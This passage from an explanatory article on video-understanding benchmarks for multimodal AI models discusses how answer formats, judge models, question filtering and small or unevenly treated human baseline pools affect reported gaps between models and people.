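| Gemini 2.0, from captions | 55.6% | 33.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from captions | 53.3% | 38.1% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% |

People score 100% because Chen and colleagues kept only the items that both of their annotators had answered correctly. Corrected for guessing, the best models' scores are about 43% on the first test and 17% on the second.

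The last three models in the table received written descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-72B instead of the pictures or clips, and did about as well as that model did with the images. The low planning scores therefore mix two kinds of error, since a model can misidentify the steps or put correctly identified steps in the wrong order. A further experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that misidentifying the steps matters a great deal. Small planners trained on instructional videos scored between 34% and 37%, but such planners reached up to 70.6% with descriptions written by people.

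The trained planners also seem to have learned particular scripts. One scored 49.2% on videos from the two collections closest to its training material and 29.4% on the other three, not far above chance.

When a multiple-choice question uses shuffled steps as its wrong options, one of those options may also be a correct plan. Suppose making tea takes four steps that can be done in two valid orders, one of which is the official answer. Three options drawn at random from the other 23 orders will include the second valid order 13% of the time. Filtering by human answers removes many such questions, but if two annotators each choose at random between the valid orders, both will pick the official one a quarter of the time, and the question will pass the filter.

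### Questions a cook or builder might ask

*ProMQA* (Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues, 2024) contains questions that someone might ask an assistant partway through a recipe, such as "What is the next step now?" The model gets the recipe and the video up to that moment, and answers in its own words. The recipe is a task graph, in which an arrow from one step to another means that the first must come before the second. For tea, one arrow runs from boiling the water to pouring it, another from placing the bag to pouring, and a third from pouring to taking the bag out. No arrow links boiling the water and placing the bag, so either can come first.

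People scored 74.5% on ProMQA, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 44.1%. VideoLLaMA 2 scored 39.8%. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 31.2% with 100 frames, slightly less than a language model that received only the recipe and the question (31.5%). People and VideoLLaMA 2 both scored lower when the cook had already made a mistake. People's scores fell from 83.5% to 65.8%, and VideoLLaMA 2's fell by about as much, from 49.4% to 32.2%. Questions about flawed cooking may simply be harder, so the model's drop does not by itself show that it relied on the recipe more than the video.

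The same team made a version about toy assembly, *ProMQA-Assembly* (2025), with 646 questions and 81 task graphs. GPT-5, reasoning before it answered, scored 58.0%, and people scored 70.7% on a sample of 20 questions. Without any pictures, GPT-5 still scored 47.1%. The table compares its two scores for the main kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Questions | Graph and question only | Also video and parts picture | Gain in points |
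|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | 152 | 49.7% | 53.3% | 3.6 |
| Missing step | 107 | 63.1% | 65.9% | 2.8 |
| Order of steps | 60 | 65.0% | 72.5% | 7.5 |
| Other past mistakes | 51 | 33.3% | 48.0% | 14.7 |
| Location of a part | 149 | 29.2% | 55.7% | 26.5 |
| All questions | 646 | 47.1% | 58.0% | 10.9 |

Questions about where a part belongs account for more than half of the total gain. Many of these probably require only a late frame that shows the toy and the picture of its parts. The video hardly helped GPT-5 on the questions closest to procedural understanding, those about the next step and missing steps. It helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more, by 11 and 12 points, so watching the video can help answer these questions. The models received only 20 frames from videos that last two minutes on average, or one every six seconds, so they may have missed some steps.

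### Spotting mistakes

Detecting a mistake also involves several tasks. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) separates identifying a step, finding when it happens and judging how well the person does it. A model that outputs "you made a mistake" may have done all three correctly, or none of them.

Accuracy can also mislead when most test samples contain no mistakes. In *EgoErrorVQA*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), which covers cooking, handicrafts, tent building and toy cars, about 70% of the multiple-choice samples contain no error, so a model that always answers "no error" would be about 70% accurate. Li and colleagues therefore also measure precision (how many of the reported errors are real) and recall (how many of the real errors the model reports). They also ask misleading questions about correct steps, such as whether the person did anything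 unnecessary, to catch models that accept whatever a question implies.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B by giving it a numbered list of steps and a video at 4 fps. The model had to find the start and end of each step and mark the faulty ones. Without training on the task, it reached an average error-detection accuracy of 84.1% on EgoPER, a collection of first-person videos of five recipes, compared with 79.7% for the best system trained on such videos.

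A stricter measure, F1, combines precision and recall and requires the reported segment to overlap enough with the real one. Qwen3.5 averaged 41.0 out of 100 on it, slightly above the best trained system (39.0). For tea, Qwen3.5 scored 41.9, below the best trained system's 44.2. The model is competitive, but it often misses mistakes, reports false ones or gets their times wrong.

It was 3 points less accurate than the best trained system at noticing omitted steps. An omission is visible only in the context of the whole procedure, whereas a spill or a wrong tool is visible within one step. On CaptainCook4D, a larger set of cooking videos, two sizes of Qwen3.5 detected errors with 69% to 70% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for the best trained system.

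Ozsoy and colleagues also found that listing which steps depend on which tended to confuse the model, because one early error affected everything after it. A plain numbered list worked better, even though it implies a fixed order, which making tea, for example, doesn't have.

*TPRU* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sequences of pictures. The model scored 34.4% on questions about putting pictures in order, while the best general video model in the comparison scored 18.8%. Ordinary video training may therefore do little to improve this ability.

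### Multiple choice or open answers

The choice of format can change the result more than the choice of model. Plizzari, Tonioni and colleagues (2025), in *Omnia de EgoTempo*, measured this on 500 questions about first-person videos that last 45 seconds on average. The questions are of ten kinds, with 50 of each. They include counting actions, predicting the next one and describing a whole sequence, such as everything a person does with a can of tomato sauce. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered all of them in its own words and then again with four options:

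| What the model received | All questions, open | All questions, four options | Action sequences, open | Action sequences, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 10.0% | 36.2% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| One frame | 9.1% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 59.2% |
| One frame per second | 39.1% | 60.9% | 36.0% | 67.4% |
| Chance | 4.9% | 25.0% | 2.2% | 25.0% |

When questions about sequences had four answer options, one frame was enough to answer 59% of them, and the rest of the video added only 8 points. A single frame can't show a sequence, but it can rule out options that mention the wrong objects. When the questions were open-ended, the rest of the video added 34 points. Shuffling the frames confirmed that order matters for these questions. It lowered open-ended scores from 36% to 12% on action sequences and from 42% to 14% on questions about what came before or after an event.

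Open answers are also hard to score because people can describe the same events in more or less detail. "She made tea", a list of the four steps and a list of twelve hand movements can all be true of one video. People scored 63.2% on EgoTempo overall, well above Gemini, but only 25% on action sequences, where Gemini scored 36%. Plizzari and colleagues suspect that people divided the actions up differently from the official answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted those answers and also judged the replies, which might favour a related model. But GPT-4o scored 40% on action sequences, so a style shared by Gemini models can't fully explain why people scored lower.

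Plizzari and colleagues also checked 100 of the judge's decisions and found four where it rejected an answer that a person would accept. In one, the model predicted that the person in the video would open the refrigerator, and the official answer was that they would reach inside it to grab something. In another, the model described a small container with an orange lid but did not name the bouillon powder in it.

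Programs that compare words are even less suitable. *DualFact+* (2026) points out that measures of word overlap fail to detect swapped roles and omitted actions. For example, "pour the water on the bag" and "pour the bag on the water" contain the same words. Scores for similarity of meaning can also be hard to interpret. In EgoErrorVQA, two language models rate each open answer from 0 to 5 by its similarity to the official one. People average only about 3.8, and Qwen2-VL-7B averages 3.3 whether it receives 8 frames or 32. On toy cars, it matches people with 3.9. Because people score so far below the maximum, the scale probably measures wording as well as understanding.

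A language model can mark answers more accurately if it knows what happened in the video. For ProMQA, Hasegawa and colleagues compared three language models' marks with a person's. When the models saw only the question, the accepted answers and the reply, the average correlation was 0.67. A written list of the steps in the video raised it to 0.76, while the recipe's task graph lowered it to 0.58. They chose GPT-4o with the list of steps as the judge, which reached 0.83. ProMQA accepts an average of 1.9 answers per question, including suggestions for repairing an earlier mistake.

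Task graphs are more useful to the people who write the official answers. The acceptable next steps are those whose prerequisites are complete, so the graph for tea shows both possible first steps. Hasegawa and colleagues found that, for the toys, even people may overlook valid next steps when they don't have the graph. Drawing a graph also requires judgement. When two annotators independently drew the arrows for the same toy, their agreement averaged 0.74 on a scale where 1 means identical arrows, and a third person had to settle the differences.

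## What does a human score from a few annotators show?

On TimeBlind, the test built from minimal pairs of short videos, people got 98.2% of instances right and the best model got 48.2%. The human figure comes from four people. Most benchmarks include a score of this kind, called a human baseline, and writers often treat the distance between it and a model's score as the distance between machines and people. Whether that is fair depends on who the people were, what they watched and how the testers combined their answers. The table gives these details for five benchmarks:

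| Benchmark | Who answered | What they watched | How the score came about | Did they also help select the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeBlind | Four evaluators | One video and one question at a time | Each person answered one of the four trials in every instance | No, eight other people did |
| REVEAL | Five students of computing or electrical engineering | Altered videos, in sets of 25 to 400 items | Share of right answers | They also checked the quality of the material |
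| Video-MME-v2 | 50 reviewers | Videos with sound | Share of right answers, and a group score | Yes, they reviewed the questions and helped revise them |
| WorldPrediction | 34 annotators for world modelling, 46 for planning | Pictures from before and after, and video clips | Two people answered each item | Yes, an item stayed only if both were right |
| Vinoground | 170 paid online workers | Full videos with sound, or 32 silent frames | The most common of ten answers | No, but they had to pass a test first |

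REVEAL is the set of stress tests that includes the rearranged cooking videos described earlier. Sethuraman and colleagues used the same five students for every human score in it, on only part of the material each time. The students judged 400 false claims, 100 clips with a removed action, 50 clips of camera movement and 25 videos in which black masks hid most of each frame. (An appendix gives larger numbers for the masked videos, 196 and 183 questions, so the size of that sample is unclear.)

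Some pools are even smaller. In the comparison of static and temporal questions by Pourreza and colleagues, one person supplied the whole human score.

### Two margins of error

A human score is uncertain because other questions or other people might have given a different result. Benchmark papers usually calculate only the uncertainty from the questions, if they calculate any.

Li and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 96.8% to 99.0% for the human score on TimeBlind, or about 1 point either side. They treat the 600 instances as independent, but the instances use only 280 different pairs of videos. If people get the instances that share a pair either all right or all wrong, the margin is closer to 1.6 points, which is still small.

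This interval describes how the same four people would do on more questions of the same kind. It does not describe how four other people would do. To see how large that second uncertainty can be, suppose that five people take a test and score 98%, 96%, 90%, 85% and 81%:

1. Their average is 90%.
2. The standard deviation of the five scores, a measure of their spread, is about 7.2 points.
3. Dividing by the square root of 5 gives the standard error of the average, about 3.2 points.
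4. With only five scores to estimate the spread from, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way, or 8.9 points.

The average for people like these could therefore be anywhere from about 81% to 99%.

Asking more questions hardly narrows this range. If each person answers 600 questions, luck moves a score of 90% by only about 1.2 points, so nearly all of the 7.2-point spread comes from real differences between the people. Further questions would measure those five people more exactly, but they would reveal nothing about anyone else. The table shows the margin of error in points for different numbers of people and questions, assuming that people vary as much as in the example:

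| People | 50 questions each | 600 questions each | 3,200 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The margin is 3.9 points when twenty people answer 50 questions each (1,000 answers) and 8.8 points when five people answer 3,200 questions each (16,000 answers).

TimeBlind's four evaluators cannot have differed as much as the five people in the example. They got 99.3% of single answers right, which means about 17 errors in 2,400 trials. Even if one person made all 17, that person would have scored 97.2% and the other three 100%.

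But four similar scores are weak evidence about everyone else. If half of all people would do badly on the test, four people chosen at random would still all do well about 6% of the time, so four good scores cannot rule this out by the usual 5% standard. Half of all people are very unlikely to do badly on a question such as whether someone opens or closes a door, but we know that from everyday experience, and the four scores add little to it. The calculation also assumes that the people were chosen at random, which none of the five papers describes.

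### When the answers help choose the questions

The perfect human score on WorldPrediction comes from keeping only the items that both annotators got right. Chen and colleagues started with 1,500 items for each task and kept 825 for world modelling and 570 for procedural planning.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how well people did before the filtering. Chen and colleagues report that the two annotators agreed on 73% of the original items for world modelling and 65% for planning. When two people choose different answers, at most one of them is right, so disagreements can add at most half their share to the average accuracy:

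| | World modelling | Procedural planning |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators right | 55% | 38% |
| Annotators disagreed | 27% | 35% |
| Lowest possible average accuracy | 55% | 38% |
| Highest possible average accuracy | 68.5% | 55.5% |

The estimate assumes that items were removed only because of the annotators' answers, and that the agreement figures are simple percentages. If Chen and colleagues had corrected these figures for chance agreement, the highest possible values would be lower.

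So the people who score 100% on the finished test got somewhere between a third and two-thirds of the original planning items right. Many of the removed items probably had no clear answer, for example because two orders of the steps would both have worked, and people shouldn't lose credit for missing those. Others may have been clear but hard, in which case the perfect score hides people's mistakes on them. The best models scored 57% on world modelling and 38% on planning, but only on the items that were kept, so those scores can't be compared with the estimates for people.

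Filtering can even create a gap between people and a model that are equally accurate. Suppose that both get 70% of questions right and make unrelated mistakes. The testers keep only the questions that two people answered correctly, and record a human score of 100%. The model still scores 70% on the remaining questions, so it appears to be 30 points behind. If new people answered those questions, they would also score 70% and the gap would disappear. In practice, people and models find some of the same questions hard, so the new people and the model would both score somewhat above 70% on the filtered test.

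Having a new group answer the questions is therefore a good remedy. For TimeBlind, Li and colleagues had eight reviewers select the instances and four other people produce the human score. The filter still helped those four, because an instance that confuses a reviewer would probably confuse an evaluator too. But it did not guarantee that they would answer correctly, and they failed 11 of the 600 instances.

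Video-MME-v2 lies between these two cases. Its 50 reviewers did not help write the questions, but they checked them, confirmed revisions with the annotators, and answered the whole set to produce the human score. *Video-MME-v2* does not state whether a reviewer was allowed to answer a question that they had already helped correct. If so, some of the 94.9% accuracy may come from memory.

Video-MME-v2 removed questions that Gemini 3 Pro could answer from text alone. It also tried drafts on strong models and rewrote wrong options that were too easy to dismiss. This improves the questions, but it can also lower the scores of the models used to test them. Together, the two kinds of revision tend to produce questions that people find clear and models find hard, which raises human scores and lowers model scores.

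A human score depends on which people take the test. Zhang and colleagues recruited workers for Vinoground through Prolific, a website where people do short tasks for pay. To keep out careless workers, they first asked each one ten easy questions about the order of two joined clips, and only those who answered all ten correctly could continue. Someone who normally gets 99% of such questions right would pass 90% of the time, but someone who gets 95% right would pass only 60% of the time, and someone who gets 80% right only 11%. The screening therefore also excludes some careful people who are slightly worse at judging order, which is the skill Vinoground measures. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as those of "an average human", but the workers who passed were probably better than average.

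### One person, several people or a vote

Li and colleagues gave the four trials of each TimeBlind instance to four different people, so the human instance accuracy of 98.2% combines different people's answers and is not any individual's score. They had good reason to do this, because someone who has just watched a girl speed up in one video may guess that she slows down in its partner, whereas a model sees each video on its own.

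Sharing the trials can also make the human score lower than an individual's would be. Suppose each person misreads 2% of instances and gets two of the four answers wrong on those. One person answering everything would get all four answers right on 98% of instances. If four such people each give one of the four answers, and they misread instances independently, each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, so all four are right on about 96% of instances (0.99⁴).

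If the evaluators' errors, about 17 in all, had fallen at random, they would have spoiled almost 17 different instances, but only 11 failed. Different people must have made mistakes on the same instances, which suggests that a few of those instances are ambiguous. Most of the missing 1.8 points may therefore reflect flaws in the test.

Vinoground's human score comes from a vote. For each question, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from ten workers and scored only the most common one. A vote can be much more accurate than the people who take part in it, because the majority outvotes occasional mistakes. The effect is largest on the group score, which requires four right answers about a pair of videos. The table shows what would happen if workers made unrelated mistakes and a coin toss settled ties:

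| Accuracy of each worker | Accuracy of the vote | Group score of one worker | Group score of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 24% | 66% |
| 80% | 98% | 41% | 92% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 66% | 99.6% |

The published group score for people is 90%. In this simple model, workers who each got slightly less than 80% of the questions right could have produced that score, and a typical worker would have had a group score of about 40%. GPT-4o, which gave one answer to each question, scored 24.6%. It could then be about 15 points behind a typical worker, compared with about 65 points behind the published human score.

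The true gap is probably much larger than 15 points, because people tend to get the same questions wrong, which makes voting less helpful, and the workers had all passed the screening test. But the vote's score alone doesn't show how well one worker does. A fairer comparison would score each worker separately, or give the model ten attempts and take its most common answer.

The reviewers for Video-MME-v2 must have divided the work. The 800 videos average 10.4 minutes, so watching all of them once takes about 139 hours. Fifty people would need more than 6,900 hours in total to do this, but the whole project, including writing and checking the questions, took 3,300. The human group score of 90.7 therefore combines answers from people who each completed part of the test. It reflects how consistent individual people are if one reviewer answered all four questions about a video, or how consistent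 reviewers are with one another if several shared the questions.

### Unequal viewing conditions

A person can watch the original video at full speed and can often replay it, while a model receives only sampled frames. This difference could explain part of the gap between their scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested its effect directly. They took 32 frames from each Vinoground video, joined them into a silent ten-second video, and had workers answer the questions again. These are the results, with GPT-4o's for comparison:

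| Viewer | Text score | Video score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, full videos with sound | 93.4% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| People, 32 silent frames | 91.4% | 90.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o, 32 frames | 54.0% | 38.2% | 24.6% |

People's group score fell by 4.8 points, so the gap to GPT-4o shrank from 65 points to 61. The workers lost both the sound and most of the frames, so the result does not show which loss mattered more. The difference in input explains only a small part of the gap.

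The same may not hold for other benchmarks. Most Vinoground videos last less than ten seconds, so 32 frames amount to more than three per second. On Video-MME-v2, GPT-5 received only about one frame every 12 seconds. A person given those frames would miss most quick actions too. The experiment would be worth repeating on TimeBlind, because many of its pairs differ in speed, force or number of repetitions, which one frame per second may not capture.

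REVEAL includes a smaller experiment in which people and models received the same frames. Sethuraman and colleagues cut still pictures into quarters and showed the quarters one after another as a four-frame video. Viewers had to combine the frames to answer, for example to read a word that ran across all four. People scored 84% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40%. When all four quarters appeared together in one picture, people scored 96% and Gemini 76%. Showing the quarters in sequence therefore lowered scores by 12 points for people and 36 for Gemini. Because both had the same information, this is better evidence of a difference in combining frames than a comparison in which people see the full video.

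In the main version of that test, the conditions were less equal. Sethuraman and colleagues replaced each frame of a video with four mostly black frames, each showing narrow strips that covered about a fifth of the picture. When the video plays fast enough, a person's vision blends the strips into a complete scene. On questions about time, people who had answered correctly from the original video were still right 97% of the time with the masked one, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several features of the test favoured people:

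- They had already answered the same questions about the original videos. Sethuraman and colleagues left an interval between the two rounds, but people may have remembered some answers.
- The open models received 64 frames. A 30-second video at 30 fps becomes 3,600 masked frames, so those models would get fewer than 2% of them.
- The strips were vertical. In trials on 25 videos, people scored 96% or more with five of six vertical layouts, but only 20% with a horizontal one.

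The last result shows how much a human score can depend on a detail of the display. Choosing a layout that people find easy is reasonable when the aim is to find tasks that only models fail, but the 97% then measures how well people do with that layout, not their general ability to combine partial views.

Comparing people who had sound with a model that didn't causes a similar problem. *Video-MME-v2* reports a human group score of 90.7 with sound but no human score without it. Gemini 3 Pro scores 49.4 with sound, 41 points below the human score. On frames alone it scores 38.2, which is 52 points below, but part of that gap comes from the missing soundtrack. Some questions ask what someone says or what a viewer hears, and people couldn't answer those from silent frames either.

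Annotators' preparation and effort also differ between benchmarks. For WorldPrediction, Chen and colleagues gave each annotator solved examples with explanations, four for world modelling and two for planning, while the general video models received only instructions. They also limited each annotator to 100 items to keep them attentive. TimeBlind's evaluators each answered 600 questions and watched about 85 minutes of short clips to do so. Tiredness may have caused a few wrong answers, although their scores were too high for it to have caused many. The engineering students who took REVEAL's tests were probably more used to technical tasks on a screen than most people.

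### How large a gap can a small pool support?

The five people discussed earlier averaged 90%, with an interval from 81% to 99%. A model that scores 48% is far below both the interval and the weakest of the five. Even allowing another 5 or 10 points for better viewing conditions and easier questions, these people did much better than the model.

A model that scores 86%, by contrast, is 4 points below the human average but inside the interval, and it beats two of the five people. This result is not enough to conclude either that the model is below human level or that it is at human level.

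REVEAL's clips with a removed action illustrate both cases. People led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 points at describing only what was visible, and by 12 points at choosing the right sequence. With 100 clips, the choice of clips alone gives the difference between two such scores a margin of error of about 12 points. The 40-point gap is well outside that margin, but the 12-point gap is no larger than it, and having only five participants adds more uncertainty. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that they give no confidence intervals and advise against reading much into differences of a few points.

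Claims that a model matches humans are particularly fragile, because the same people can have several scores. A model with a group score of 87% on Vinoground would score above the workers who saw 32 silent frames (85.2%) but below the workers who saw the full videos (90.0%). It might also score above a typical individual worker but below the workers' vote. Whether its makers could claim human-level performance would depend on which of these figures they chose.

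There is a good argument that none of this matters much for a diagnostic test, which is meant to find out what a model cannot do. Such a test needs people only to show that the questions have answers. If one careful viewer finds the answer, the video must contain it, even if other people would miss it. Sethuraman and colleagues take this view when they describe their human scores as ceilings. TimeBlind's four evaluators are enough to show this. If they had all guessed, they would have got about 38 of the 600 instances right, and they got 589. Nearly every instance must therefore contain enough information for an attentive person to tell the two videos apart.

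However, when people answer correctly after watching the full video, they show that the answer is in the video, but it may not be in the frames the model received. To show that those frames contain the answer, researchers need to test people on the same frames or analyze the frames themselves. Calling a human score a "ceiling" can also mislead. Five students got 82% of the removed-action questions right, but a model could score higher.

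A claim about people in general requires a larger group, chosen to resemble the population in question, whose members did not help select or correct the questions. Proof that the questions have answers is not enough. Testers who publish a human score should also report how they recruited people, what instructions and practice they gave, which frames and sound people received, and how many people answered each question. They should include each person's score, because readers cannot calculate the margin of error over people from a single combined figure.

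Including more people need not cost much more, because each person can answer fewer questions. Li and colleagues collected 2,400 human answers for TimeBlind, 600 from each of four people. They could have collected the same number from 48 people answering 50 questions each. Even if those people had varied as much as the five in the example, the margin of error from sampling people would have been about 2.4 points.
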